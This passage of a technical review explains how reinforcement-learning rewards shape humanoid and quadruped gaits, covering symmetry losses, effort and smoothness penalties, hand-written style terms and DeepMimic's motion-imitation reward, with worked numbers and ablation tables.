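If $\pi$ limps on the left leg, its mirror image $\pi'$ limps on the right. The physics and the 2017 reward are the same for both, provided that the body and the course are symmetric. Mirroring does not change forward speed. It reverses the signs of sideways speed and distance from the centre line, but the reward squares both. The effort penalty adds up the same commands in a different order. Mishra and colleagues observe that, for a four-legged body, every trajectory has a mirrored one with the same sequence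 of rewards. The two policies therefore have equal returns, and if one is optimal, so is the other.

This proves that the reward cannot prefer one side to the other. Whether an even gait scores as well as a limp is a separate matter. As a simplification, let one number $\theta$ describe how uneven the gait is, positive when the left leg does more of the work and negative when the right leg does. Mirroring turns $\theta$ into $-\theta$, so

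$$J(\theta) = J(-\theta)$$

and for a smooth $J$ the slope at $\theta = 0$ must be zero. An even gait can be at the top of a hill, at the bottom of a valley, or on flat ground. At the bottom of a valley, any accidental lean to one side grows until the body has a clear limp. On flat ground, nothing brings the gait back to the middle.

The squared effort penalty slightly favors equal effort from both legs. In the 2017 reward, the penalty is 0.0100 points a step for a pair of leg motors at strengths 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.0104 for a pair at 0.6 and 0.4. Even if six pairs were this uneven, the extra penalty would be 0.0024 points a step, less than 0.1% of the humanoid's reward. A small gain in speed or stability from leading with one leg would outweigh it.

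Chance early in training decides which side the gait favors. The policy network has separate, randomly initialized weights for its left and right inputs, so its first movements are already lopsided. If a lunge off the right foot happens to do better than expected, PPO makes it more likely, and the network gets more practice in those states than in their mirror images. Switching sides later would mean passing through gaits that stumble, so the asymmetry can become a local optimum. If this account is right, limps should occur on the left and right about equally often across many seeds.

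Yu and colleagues found that symmetric bodies usually learned uneven gaits when trained without a symmetry rule. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) describes a similar asymmetry between goals, where a robot that has learned to climb a box in front of it may turn around to climb one behind it instead of climbing backwards.

Uneven movement is sometimes correct, however. According to the same work, climbing a tall box takes an asymmetric movement even though the task treats front and back alike. Yu and colleagues gave their humanoid a 10-kilogram object to carry in its right hand, and it moved more vigorously on its left side to compensate. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) gives the example of a humanoid with a rusty left arm. In the last two cases the body is no longer symmetric, so the mirror argument does not apply.

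### Measuring the faults

For limping, a common measure is the symmetry index, which Yu and colleagues took from clinical research on gait:

$$SI = \frac{2\,|X_L - X_R|}{X_L + X_R}$$

$X_L$ and $X_R$ are the same quantity measured for the left and right legs. Yu and colleagues use the average joint torque. The index is 0 for a perfectly even gait and 2 when one leg supplies all the torque. For a running biped it was 0.498 without the symmetry rule and 0.003 with it. Yu and colleagues print a percent sign after the formula, but these values are almost certainly fractions, because a difference of half a percent would be invisible.

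Because the index averages over time, it can miss shaking and limping. The jerky biped trained with a low penalty on effort had an index of 0.042, better than the 0.113 of a calmer one trained with supporting forces but no symmetry rule, because the jerky biped's legs shake about equally. The index also misses a limp in timing if the average torques match, and an index of leg torques ignores the arms. Scoring the policy by how far its command in a mirrored state differs from the mirrored command avoids the averaging. But as Mishra and colleagues note, a symmetric policy can produce both a walk with alternating legs and a gallop in which the left and right legs move together. Human gait is not perfectly even either, as *Relationship Between Arm Swing Angles and Intervertebral Spinal Rotation Angles* notes that healthy people also swing their arms unevenly.

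Shaking increases the change in action, the average of $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert$ over an episode. This value also depends on the control rate and on whether the command is a torque or a target angle, so values from different papers may not be comparable. For example, if a target angle swings smoothly by half a radian each way once a second, it changes by up to 0.10 radians per decision at 30 decisions a second but only 0.05 at 60, though the motion is identical. The measure also doesn't detect unnatural poses, so a humanoid that holds its arms still overhead gets a perfect score for the arms.

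Cost of transport measures wasted effort, and engineers use it to compare different bodies at different speeds:

$$\mathrm{CoT} = \frac{P}{m g v}$$

Here $P$ is power, $m$ is mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $v$ is speed, so the result has no units. Researchers calculate $P$ in different ways. Ayyıldız and Polat add up the absolute value of the power at every joint, including joints that are braking, while Escontrela and colleagues count only the positive part. If one joint delivers 100 watts while another absorbs 60, the first method gives 160 watts and the second gives 100. The humanoid's cost of transport of about 1.1 in the 2026 study is therefore not comparable with the values that Escontrela and colleagues report for their quadruped.

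The measure is good at detecting violent shaking, which researchers can miss if they check only whether the body reaches the right speed, but poor at detecting odd posture. Mechanical power is torque times joint speed, so an arm held still overhead uses none, although a person's shoulder muscles would tire and a real motor would heat up. In Ayyıldız and Polat's study, the humanoid with locked arms had about the same cost of transport on flat ground (1.1) as the one with the human-like arm swing, but it walked a third more slowly.

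Distance from recorded motion is the difference between the body's joint angles and those in a reference clip, usually after the two are aligned in time. It captures posture, including that of the arms, which the other measures mostly miss. But the result depends on the clip, so a natural walk with longer steps than the clip shows can score worse than a stiff copy of the clip. The measure also barely detects shaking, since a tremor of 0.4 degrees hardly changes an average error of several degrees. It can't be used for a body with no recorded counterpart, such as the six-legged creature that Yu and colleagues trained.

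Human raters can judge the whole movement, including faults that nobody thought to measure. They cannot see torque or heat, and they may miss a fast, small tremor on video. Their ratings also depend on who they are, how the body is drawn and what they are asked, so scores from two studies are hard to compare. Often the only raters are the researchers, as with the 2017 humanoids.

### Why no measure of naturalness is standard

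The measures do not rank gaits in the same order. Among Yu and colleagues' three walking bipeds, the jerky one ranked last on torque but second on symmetry. In the 2026 study, the in-phase arms did better than the human pattern on torque but worse on power. Combining the measures into one score would require a weight for each, and no experiment can determine how many degrees of arm posture should count as much as a given amount of shaking.

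There is also no agreed target gait. People walk differently, and *Evaluation of Arm Swing Features and Asymmetry during Gait in Parkinson’s Disease* reports that researchers still debate how much of arm swing is passive and how much is driven by muscles. The target is even less clear for a robot. Ayyıldız and Polat caution that a robot's shape and motors can change which coordination works best, so a human gait may not be the most efficient.

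A measure loses much of its value as a test once it becomes part of the reward. Liu and Lau's comparison with a simplified walking model had this weakness. Similarly, a policy trained with a penalty on changes in action will have small changes in action whether or not its arms flail.

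## Penalties for effort and jerk, and symmetry rules

Engineers can correct a faulty gait by adding a style reward, a set of terms that score how the body moves regardless of its goal. Hand-written terms need only quantities that the simulator can compute, not recorded motion. The 2017 humanoid had one such term, an effort penalty, but its weight was too low to keep the arms still. Raising the weight could reduce the arm movement, but it can also stop the body from walking at all.

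### The effort penalty's dilemma

Suppose a walker earns 3 points a step for each metre per second of speed, up to 1 metre per second, and loses $w$ points for each unit of effort. The table gives invented speeds and efforts for four behaviours, and the reward each would earn at three values of $w$.

| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Effort | $w = 0.02$ | $w = 0.4$ | $w = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
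| Standing still | 0 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.40 | −4.0 |
| First clumsy steps | 0.5 | 8 | 1.34 | −1.70 | −30.5 |
| Jerky walk | 1 | 6 | 2.88 | 0.60 | −21.0 |
| Relaxed walk | 1 | 2 | 2.96 | 2.20 | −5.0 |

At the lightest weight, the relaxed walk scores only 0.08 points more than the jerky one, a gap of less than 3%, so training may settle on either. At a weight of 0.4, the relaxed walk scores much higher than the jerky one, but a body that has not yet learned to walk cannot produce it. Its slow, strenuous first steps score 1.3 points less than standing still, so PPO makes stepping less likely. At a weight of 4, standing still scores highest of the four behaviours, so a better search would not help.

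The first steps score better than standing still only if $w$ is below about 0.21, while the relaxed walk does so for any $w$ below 3. Between those values, the right gait earns the most reward, but training still gets stuck at standing. A weight of 0.2 would work in this example, but nobody knows the efforts in advance. A clumsy walker also falls and loses all later reward, which lowers the workable weight further.

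Yu and colleagues ran into this with their walking biped, which stood still or slowly fell over under the full penalty. Their reward has five parts:

$$r = -w_v\,|\bar v - \hat v| \;-\; \sum_i w_i\,|\phi_i| \;-\; w_l\,|c| \;+\; E_a \;-\; w_e\,\lVert a\rVert$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average forward speed over the last two seconds, $\hat v$ the target speed, $\phi_i$ the three angles by which the torso or head is turned from upright and straight ahead, $c$ the sideways distance from the track, $E_a$ the bonus for not falling and $a$ the list of joint torques. For the biped walking at 1 metre a second, $w_v$ is 3, $E_a$ is 4 and $w_e$ is 0.4.

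With these weights, a biped that stands still earns at most 4 − 3 = 1 point a step. One that walks at the target speed with the full method's torque of 2.01 earns about 4 − 0.4 × 2.01 = 3.2, if it stays upright and on course. Even the jerky walk, with a torque of 5.96, would earn about 1.6. Walking earns more than standing still, so plain PPO was in a local optimum, and lowering the penalty was not the only way to escape it.

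### Supporting forces that fade

Yu and colleagues kept the heavy penalty and made the first steps easier. During training, two outside forces act on the pelvis, as if invisible springs held it. One pulls the body back toward the centre line, and the other pushes it forward when it is slower than the target:

$$F_{\text{side}} = -k_p\,y - 0.1\,k_p\,\dot y, \qquad F_{\text{forward}} = k_d\,(\hat v - v)$$

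Both $k_p$ and $k_d$ start at 2,000. In SI units, a biped that drifts 10 centimetres sideways, or moves 0.1 metres a second too slowly, receives a force of roughly 200 newtons, about 40% of its weight. The effort penalty counts only the body's own torques, so the supported body can take its first steps without falling or straining, and the penalty can favour steps that take less effort from the beginning.

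The assisting forces then have to be removed without the gait collapsing. Yu and colleagues tried two schedules. In the first, whenever the policy earns 80% of its original return, the program weakens the forces as far as it can while the policy still earns 60%. In the second, the forces weaken every three seconds within an episode, and the whole range of forces shifts down once the policy can balance for six seconds and earn 70% of its original return. The balance test alone is not enough, because a policy could pass it by standing still. Both schedules produced symmetric walking and running, but the second needed about half as much data. The last stage of training uses no assisting forces.

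Yu and colleagues also tried two aids that did not work. The first was a pair of walls, meant to keep the body upright, that moved apart during training. The character learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and finally fell. The second, a virtual treadmill, failed even at the easiest stage, perhaps because matching a moving floor is as hard as walking.

### The mirror-symmetry loss

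The second part of the method deals with limping, which arises because nothing in the reward pulls an uneven gait back to the middle. Yu and colleagues penalize the difference between the policy's command in a state and the mirror image of its command in the mirrored state:

$$L_{\text{sym}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \left\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - M\!\left(\pi_\theta(M(s_i))\right)\right\rVert^2$$

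As before, $M$ swaps left and right, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's command without exploration noise. $B$ is the batch size, here 20,000 samples. Suppose the policy commands 10 units of torque at the left hip and −4 at the right in some state. In the mirrored state it should command −4 at the left and 10 at the right. If it commands −2 and 8 instead, mirroring that gives 8 and −2, which differs from the original command by 2 at each hip. The sample therefore adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the loss.

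Training minimizes $L_{\text{PPO}} + 4\,L_{\text{sym}}$, where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's usual objective with its sign reversed. The symmetry term is part of this loss and not of the reward. The reason is the way policy-gradient methods estimate a slope. If $\tau$ is an episode, $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability under the policy and $R(\tau)$ its return, then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau) \;+\; \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta R(\tau)$$

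These methods estimate only the first sum. That is correct for ordinary rewards, because they depend on what the body did and not directly on the network's weights $\theta$, which makes the second sum zero. The symmetry penalty does depend directly on $\theta$, so adding it to the reward would make the second sum nonzero, and the estimate would omit it. If the penalty is added to the loss instead, the program can calculate its gradient exactly from the network.

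Rewarding an even gait directly, for instance with the symmetry index, has other drawbacks. Computing the index takes at least one full stride, so the reward would come late, and a policy early in training has no regular stride to measure. A penalty on commands also lets the body move unevenly when it carries a load on one side, whereas a penalty on uneven poses would probably make it use a lot of torque to keep its poses even.

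### What each part contributed

Yu and colleagues trained the biped and a full humanoid to walk and to run, leaving out the supporting forces, the mirror loss, or both. Without the supporting forces, the bodies typically failed to move forward, with or without the mirror loss. The table compares the policies that learned to move.

| Task | Training | Average torque | Symmetry index |
|---|---|---|---|
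| Biped, walking | Forces and mirror loss | 2.01 | 0.015 |
| | Forces only | 2.98 | 0.113 |
| | Plain PPO, a quarter of the effort penalty | 5.96 | 0.042 |
| Biped, running | Forces and mirror loss | 5.57 | 0.003 |
| | Forces only | 6.05 | 0.498 |
| Humanoid, walking | Forces and mirror loss | 6.20 | 0.008 |
| | Forces only | 7.84 | 0.069 |
| Humanoid, running | Forces and mirror loss | 17.10 | 0.014 |
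| | Forces only | 18.56 | 0.039 |

The mirror loss made every gait more even. It also cut torque, by 33% and 21% for walking and about 8% for running, and sped up training, most clearly for running. The table gives no spread across seeds, so the smaller differences may be chance. But the running biped's limp measured 0.498 and nearly disappeared with the mirror loss, a change too large to dismiss as chance.

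In *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion*, Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019) interpret Yu and colleagues' learning curves as showing that the mirror loss roughly doubled the speed of learning when combined with the supporting forces. But without those forces, it brought no significant gain over plain PPO and did harm in one humanoid task.

### Gaits that follow from saving effort

Yu and colleagues did not specify a gait, yet the gait changed with the target speed. The biped walked at 1 metre a second and ran at 5, with both feet off the ground between steps. A six-legged creature used all its legs at 2 metres a second and lifted its front pair at 4. A four-legged one trotted at 2 metres a second. At 7, it trotted with some random seeds and galloped with others, so even this reward did not determine a single gait.

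For *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Fu, Kumar, Malik and Pathak trained four-legged robots to move at set speeds while minimizing mechanical energy. On flat ground, the robots developed different gaits at different speeds, resembling those of horses and sheep. On rough ground, their steps became irregular.

This approach fits what biologists know about animals, which keep their energy use per metre low by changing gait as they speed up. It doesn't need a list of gaits, but the resulting gait still depends on the body. Yu and colleagues set each joint's torque limits from a rough estimate of its strength, and the gait was particularly sensitive to these limits. When they made the humanoid's legs much stronger, it hopped. They also adjusted the reward for each body and speed, with the weight on effort ranging from 0.15 to 0.4 and the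 bonus for not falling from 4 to 11.

### Four ways to enforce symmetry

Abdolhosseini and colleagues compared the mirror loss with three alternatives. The simplest duplicates the data by adding, for every state and command in a batch, the mirrored state and command with the same reward. Mishra and colleagues did this for a simulated quadruped, slowing data collection to bring it closer to a real robot's pace. Over ten seeds, the mirrored data gave better scores in both walking and running, typically after fewer episodes.

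A second method uses a clock to split each stride in half. In the first half, the policy runs as usual. In the second, the program mirrors the state, runs the same policy on it and mirrors the resulting command. This method is easy to add, but it fixes the duration of every step in advance, and the command can jump at the halfway point.

The third method builds symmetry into the network. It uses one network $f$, of any design, to compute the command to the left limbs as $f(s, M(s))$ and the command to the right limbs as $f(M(s), s)$, where $M(s)$ is the mirror image of the state $s$. Mirroring the state swaps the two inputs, which swaps the two commands, so the policy is exactly symmetric whatever its weights. This method needs more code changes than the others. It is also sensitive to the routine rescaling of inputs by past averages, which can treat left and right differently.

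Adding mirrored copies of the data can distort PPO's probability ratio, because the old policy did not produce the mirrored commands and may have been very unlikely to. For example, if the old policy gave the real command a probability density of 0.5 and its mirrored copy a density of 0.001, and the new policy raises the mirrored command's density to 0.01, the ratio for that command is 10. If the command is good, PPO's limit of 1.2 stops any further increase even though the command is still rare, but PPO has no such limit for a bad command, so the high ratio produces a very large update.

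*Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* corrects this by dividing by the density of the real command, 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.02. PPO then keeps raising the probability of a good mirrored command. The correction assumes that the policy starts nearly symmetric, with small random weights. With this change, duplicated data gave the highest return and the fastest learning on four tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and climbing a box with a four-legged robot. The mirror loss made policies more symmetric but slowed learning, and more so at higher weights. Abdolhosseini and colleagues had found the mirror loss more effective than duplication in many of their walking tasks, and not very sensitive to its weight. The difference may come from the correction or from the tasks, since only the earlier experiments used walking characters.

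*PhoneBot* (2026), which describes a low-cost humanoid robot that reuses smartphones, also uses duplication. The robot's two sides are alike, but policies trained without mirroring learned a gait in which the left foot always led and the right foot supported the body. To correct this, each PPO update trains the policy on every sample and its mirrored copy. The value function trains only on the real samples, because some of its inputs refer to fixed directions in the world and cannot be mirrored properly.

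### Symmetric policies that limp or hop

All four methods aim at a symmetric policy, but a symmetric policy can still produce an asymmetric gait. Mirror symmetry relates the command in one state to the command in the mirrored state, but it doesn't determine which of the two states the body visits. Abdolhosseini and colleagues point out that a symmetric policy can learn to keep one foot always in front, which may help with balance. A body that starts with its left foot ahead can continue that way indefinitely, because it never reaches the mirrored state, where the policy would lead with the right foot.

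A different problem occurs when a body stands with its feet exactly side by side. This state is its own mirror image, so $s = M(s)$, and a perfectly symmetric policy must give

$$\pi(s) = \pi(M(s)) = M(\pi(s))$$

Both legs then get the same command, so neither can step first. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* notes that the body could jump with both legs, but it would land in another symmetric state and escape only if something outside the policy, such as noise, disturbed it. Nearby states have a similar problem because the network's output changes gradually from one state to the next. The clock method handles this best because the clock determines which leg's turn it is.

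Hopping of this sort occurred in Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo in the Steps*, who trained the Unitree G1 humanoid to cross narrow beams, stakes and separated boxes. With the mirror loss but no other rule about the legs' timing, the policy could settle into short hops on two feet. On a small foothold this is dangerous, because a two-footed landing leaves little margin for error. Their remedy is a second term in the loss:

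$$L_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\lVert v\rVert > v_0)\,\left[\max\left(0, \cos(a^L, a^R)\right)\right]^2\right]$$

The vectors $a^L$ and $a^R$ are the commands to the left and right legs, and the term applies only above a speed $v_0$ of 0.25. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so identical commands incur the full penalty of 1. When the commands oppose each other, the cosine is negative and the penalty is zero.

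With this term, the share of time with both feet on the ground fell from 0.806 to 0.308. On the box course, adding both the mirror loss and the new term raised the rate of successful crossings from 85.0% to 96.7%, but this comparison does not show how much each contributed. The foot-contact comparison isolates the new term, but Lee and colleagues do not report that measure for a policy with neither term, so the claim that the mirror loss encouraged the hopping rests more on their explanation than on a measurement.

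The hopping occurred even though the reward already included a term that favoured contact with one foot at a time and a small style reward learned from recorded motion. The new term would also discourage a two-footed jump where a wide gap requires one.

### Smoother commands

An effort penalty is a poor way to stop shaking because it ignores the order of the commands. A motor that alternates between full strength forward (1) and full strength backward (−1) has a squared effort of 1 at every step, the same as a motor that pushes steadily at full strength. An action-rate penalty, $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$, is 4 at every step for the alternating motor and 0 for the steady one.

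The same penalty has little effect on slow flailing. If an arm's command swings smoothly between −1 and 1 once a second, and the policy acts 50 times a second, the command changes by at most about 0.13 per step. The square of that is 0.016, about 1/250 of the penalty for shaking. A weight large enough to stop the flailing would therefore penalize any quick movement, including the sudden step that prevents a fall. The effort penalty's dilemma also arises here in a milder form. In the *FastTD3* experiments, penalties that smoothed one algorithm's gait hindered PPO.

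A Lipschitz constraint limits how sharply the policy reacts to a change in what the body senses:

$$\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s')\rVert \le K\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

If a policy's Lipschitz constant $K$ is 2 and the sensed state changes by 0.1 between two steps, the command can change by at most 0.2, so a tiny sensor error cannot flip a motor from one extreme to the other. *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to humanoid robots by adding to the training loss a penalty on the policy's gradient with respect to its inputs. Like the mirror loss, this penalty depends directly on the network, so the training program can differentiate it exactly. It replaces the usual action-rate penalties and command filters but, like those penalties, sets no limit on posture.

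### Thirteen terms for a four-legged robot

Engineers combine many such terms. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues published a widely used set in 2021 for training four-legged robots, and Escontrela and colleagues list it in an appendix. Two of its 15 terms form the task reward, with weights of 1.0 for matching the commanded speed and 0.5 for matching the commanded turning rate. The other 13 are style terms. The faults in the table follow from the definitions of the terms.

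| Style term | Weight | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed of the trunk | −2 | Bouncing |
| Rolling and pitching speed of the trunk | −0.05 | Wobbling |
| Tilt of the trunk | −0.01 | Leaning |
| Joint torque | −0.00001 | Wasted effort |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | Shaking joints |
| Change in action | −0.01 | Jerky commands |
| Contacts other than the feet | −1 | Bumping or crawling on the knees |
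| Ending the episode early | −0.5 | Falling |
| Joint below its lower limit | −10 | Bending a joint too far one way |
| Joint above its upper limit | −10 | Bending a joint too far the other way |
| Torque beyond the motor's limit | −0.0002 | Commands that a real motor cannot carry out |
| Time each foot spends in the air | +1 | Rapid, tiny steps |
| Large contact forces | −1 | Stamping |

The weights are hard to compare because the quantities they multiply have different units. Joint torques with a combined size of 50 newton-metres subtract only 0.0005 points as the appendix defines the term, or 0.025 if the code squares them. The task reward is at most 1.5. The torque penalty is therefore as light as the 2017 effort penalty, and other terms must provide most of the restraint on the legs.

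The full set of 13 style terms worked in simulation. Escontrela and colleagues trained one policy on a task reward alone and another with the style terms added. Without them, the robot vibrated its legs, and its cost of transport was 14.0 at a commanded speed of 0.4 metres a second and 5.2 at 1.6. With them, the cost of transport was between 1.4 and 1.5. The comparison also included a motion prior, which is covered with the results on real robots.

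However, the vibrating policy's average speed was closer to the command than that of the policy with style terms at all but the slowest speed. At a command of 1.6 metres a second, the vibrating policy averaged 1.61 and the policy with style terms averaged 1.67. The differences are small and concern only average speeds, but they suggest that vibration may have earned slightly more task reward than the calmer gait. If so, the vibration was reward hacking and not merely the result of an underdetermined objective, and the style terms had to outweigh the extra task reward.

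None of the 13 terms concerns left-right symmetry, or arms, which the robot lacks. Lee and colleagues' reward for the G1 has 20 hand-written terms in addition to the task reward and the learned style reward. One penalizes any movement of the upper body away from a default pose, which can stop the arms from flailing but also discourages them from swinging as a person's do.

### Writing down what makes a walk human

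Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, tried to get humanlike movement from the G1 without recorded motion by writing a reward term for each trait they wanted. Walking has a term for a straight knee while the leg bears weight, because policies often walk in a crouch. It also has terms for lifting the foot clear of the ground and the timing of foot contacts. Running has terms for a strong push-off and short contacts. A label for the current gait switches the relevant terms on and the others off, so a reward for keeping both feet planted while standing doesn't interfere with running.

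For the arms, they reward low angular momentum about the vertical axis:

$$R = -L_{\text{total}}^2 - 0.4\,(L_{\text{left arm}} - L_{\text{right arm}})^2$$

The first term favours arms that cancel the twist from the legs. The second is zero when both arms carry the same angular momentum. Because the arms are on opposite sides of the body, this happens when one swings forward as the other swings back. Arms that swing forward together have opposite angular momenta and are penalized. Peng, Bao and Zhou acknowledge that other researchers have found opposite arm swing as a by-product of saving energy, but they preferred to require it directly.

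In simulation, one policy stood, walked and ran at up to 3 metres a second, and the angular momentum of the arms largely cancelled that of the legs. The real robot was shown standing, walking and stopping, but not running. No reported experiment removed the arm term or compared the reward with another, so the results don't show how much of the arm swing came from that term.

Hand-written terms need no recordings and suit any body a simulator can represent, including the six-legged creature, for which no recording exists. But someone has to notice each fault or trait and find a formula for it. The arm term above, for example, applies to momentum about only one axis, so arms held overhead could satisfy it by swinging in the right rhythm. Every added term also needs a weight, and may conflict with the others or create a new way to score well. Yu and colleagues, who used far fewer terms, judged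 their motion more natural than earlier reinforcement learning results but not on a par with animation that draws on real motion data.

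## DeepMimic: rewarding the body for tracking a recorded motion

DeepMimic's reward compares the simulated body with a recording of a person walking. This covers the arms, the timing of the steps and the tilt of the trunk at once, without a separate term for each fault. Peng and colleagues write that DeepMimic's components had existed for some time, and claim only their combination as new.

### The clip and the phase variable

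DeepMimic learns each skill from one recorded clip of roughly 0.5 to 5 seconds. Peng and colleagues took clips from public motion-capture collections, cleaned them by hand and converted them to fit the simulated body, a step called retargeting.

The target pose changes over time, so the policy's input includes a phase variable $\phi$, which rises from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. For a repeating motion such as walking, $\phi$ then returns to 0. In the walking clip, $\phi$ rises by about 0.026 at each decision. Of the 197 numbers the humanoid's policy receives, only $\phi$ depends on the clip. The input doesn't include the target poses, so the policy has to learn from the reward which pose belongs to each value of $\phi$.

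### The reward

The reward at each step combines imitation with the task:

$$r_t = 0.7\,r^I_t + 0.3\,r^G_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the style reward, which measures how well the body matches the clip, and $r^G_t$ is the task reward. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the total cannot exceed 1. The style reward has four terms:

$$r^I_t = 0.65\,r^p_t + 0.1\,r^v_t + 0.15\,r^e_t + 0.1\,r^c_t$$

$$r^p_t = \exp\Big[-2\sum_j \lVert \hat q_j \ominus q_j\rVert^2\Big] \qquad r^v_t = \exp\Big[-0.1\sum_j \lVert \hat{\dot q}_j - \dot q_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

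$$r^e_t = \exp\Big[-40\sum_e \lVert \hat p_e - p_e\rVert^2\Big] \qquad r^c_t = \exp\Big[-10\,\lVert \hat p_c - p_c\rVert^2\Big]$$

A hat marks the value in the clip. The pose term $r^p$ compares the rotation $q_j$ of each joint $j$ with the clip's, where $\ominus$ gives the angle between two rotations in radians. The velocity term $r^v$ compares how fast the joints turn. The term $r^e$ compares the positions $p_e$ of the two hands and two feet, in metres, and $r^c$ compares the position $p_c$ of the centre of mass, also in metres.

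Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows. The multipliers inside the exponentials set how much error each term tolerates:

| Term | Most it can contribute to the total reward | Single error that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.455 | One joint off by 34 degrees |
| Joint velocity | 0.070 | One joint off by 2.6 radians a second |
| Hands and feet | 0.105 | One hand off by 13 centimetres |
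| Centre of mass | 0.070 | Off by 26 centimetres |

### What a flailing arm now costs

Suppose the recorded walker's arm hangs at the side and the simulated humanoid holds its arm one radian (57 degrees) away from that position, with every other joint correct. The pose term falls from 1 to $\exp(-2) = 0.135$, which lowers the total reward by 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.865, or about 0.39 out of 1. If the hand is half a metre from the shoulder, it is also 48 centimetres from its target, which reduces the hands-and-feet term to nearly zero and lowers the total reward by another 0.10.

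In the 2017 DeepMind reward, running the arms at half strength cost 0.8% of the total, and a tiny gain in speed made up for it. With DeepMimic's reward, no gain in speed can. When the task is to travel in a given direction, the task reward is

$$r^G_t = \exp\left[-2.5\,\max(0,\ v^* - v)^2\right]$$

where $v$ is the speed in that direction and $v^*$ the desired speed. It reaches its maximum at $v^*$ and contributes at most 0.3 to the total, less than the 0.39 that the arm loses through the pose term alone. An arm movement could still be worthwhile if it prevented a fall.

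Small deviations from the recorded motion lower the reward only slightly, which leaves the body some freedom to adjust its balance or reach a target. A shoulder that is 0.1 radians off lowers the reward by 0.009, and one that is 0.5 radians off lowers it by 0.18.

However, the exponential gives training little signal to reduce large errors. At two radians the pose term is already almost 0, so moving the arm from three radians off to two adds almost no reward. The errors of all the joints are also summed inside one exponential. With one shoulder a radian off, the pose term cannot rise above 0.135 however well the legs match, and any improvement in the legs adds about a seventh of the reward it would if the shoulder matched.

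The reward penalizes shaking much less than errors in posture. In the earlier example, a joint that reverses direction at every decision moves only 1.6 degrees at 30 decisions a second, which barely affects the pose term. Its speed is off by 1.7 radians a second at each reversal, so the velocity term falls to 0.76 and the total reward falls by 0.017. Even if every joint shook, the velocity term could lower the total reward by at most 0.07. This small penalty may be why later systems for real robots combine tracking with a penalty on changes in action.

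The clip also determines which leg leads. Without a clip, a limp and its mirror image earn the same return, but a policy tracking a clip loses most of its pose reward if it puts the right foot forward when the clip has the left foot forward. The resulting gait is about as even as the recording, so the humanoid would learn to limp from a clip of a limping person.

### Starting in the middle of the clip

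Training can fail to find the motion even with a good reward. If every episode starts at the beginning of a backflip clip, the humanoid has to learn to jump before it can learn to land. Until it can land, jumping scores worse than staying on the ground. The humanoid also has to complete a rotation by accident before the reward can reinforce one, which is very unlikely because a flip depends on a precise take-off.

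Peng and colleagues avoid this with reference state initialization. Each episode starts with the humanoid in the pose from a random moment in the clip, moving at the recorded speed. Some episodes begin on the ground and others upside down in mid-air, so the policy can practise the landing before it can jump, and it encounters high-scoring states that it could not yet reach by itself.

The second device is early termination. When the head, the torso or certain other parts touch the ground, the episode ends and the humanoid earns no reward for the remaining time. Heess and colleagues also ended episodes at a fall, but Peng and colleagues measured how much this affects imitation. They trained four skills with both devices and with each one removed. The table gives the normalized return, where 1 is a perfect score at every step.

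| Skill | Both devices | No reference state initialization | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin-kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early termination, the backflip policy fell over and then imitated the motion while lying on the ground, according to Robohub. It could still earn reward this way because a body on its back can bend its hips and knees on schedule, and the pose and velocity terms make up three quarters of the style reward. Early termination prevents this by ending the episode when the body falls.

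The backflip without reference state initialization is more troubling because its return of 0.730 is only 8% below that of the full method, even though the humanoid just made a small backward hop and stayed upright. The hop presumably matches the clip well enough while the recorded person stands, crouches and lands, so it loses reward mainly during the flight.

Robohub writes that the policy "just cheats by hopping backwards". This report classes the hop as a local optimum, not reward hacking, because the real backflip scores higher and the policy failed to find it. But the margin is small. In a separate evaluation, which started episodes at random moments and stopped them at a fall, the successful backflip scored 0.729. The two evaluations are not directly comparable, but a return of 0.73 alone does not show whether the humanoid did a flip. Peng and colleagues identified the hop by looking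 at the motion.

Neither device made much difference to walking, since the imitation reward was enough to produce an ordinary gait. The figures come mostly from a single training run per setting, although Peng and colleagues report consistent behaviour where they repeated runs. The evaluation also started every episode from a fixed state, which favours policies trained that way and may explain why the spin-kick scored slightly higher without random starts.

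Taylor, Bashkirov and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement*, adapted both devices to a real 30-centimetre humanoid at Sony Interactive Entertainment. Their robot's joints did not match the human performer's, so they kept a list of start poses instead of starting from the clip. Whenever the simulated robot came close enough to the clip, the program added its pose to the list, and a fixed share of later episodes began from poses on the list. They also ended an episode if any part of the robot turned too far from its target orientation, even if the robot had not fallen. This rule would probably end an episode with the backward hop, which stays upright while the clip is upside down.

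### Walking and running on different bodies

Using both devices, Peng and colleagues trained the humanoid on 24 skills. Their main measure is normalized return, calculated over 20 seconds for repeating skills and over the length of the clip for others. They did not evaluate the gaits with human raters or with the measures of symmetry and effort described earlier.

| Body | Weight (kg) | Walk | Run | Backflip | Spin-kick |
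|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| Atlas robot | 169.8 | 0.988 | 0.846 | 0.630 | 0.477 |
| T-Rex | 54.5 | 0.979 | – | – | – |
| Dragon | 72.5 | 0.990 | – | – | – |

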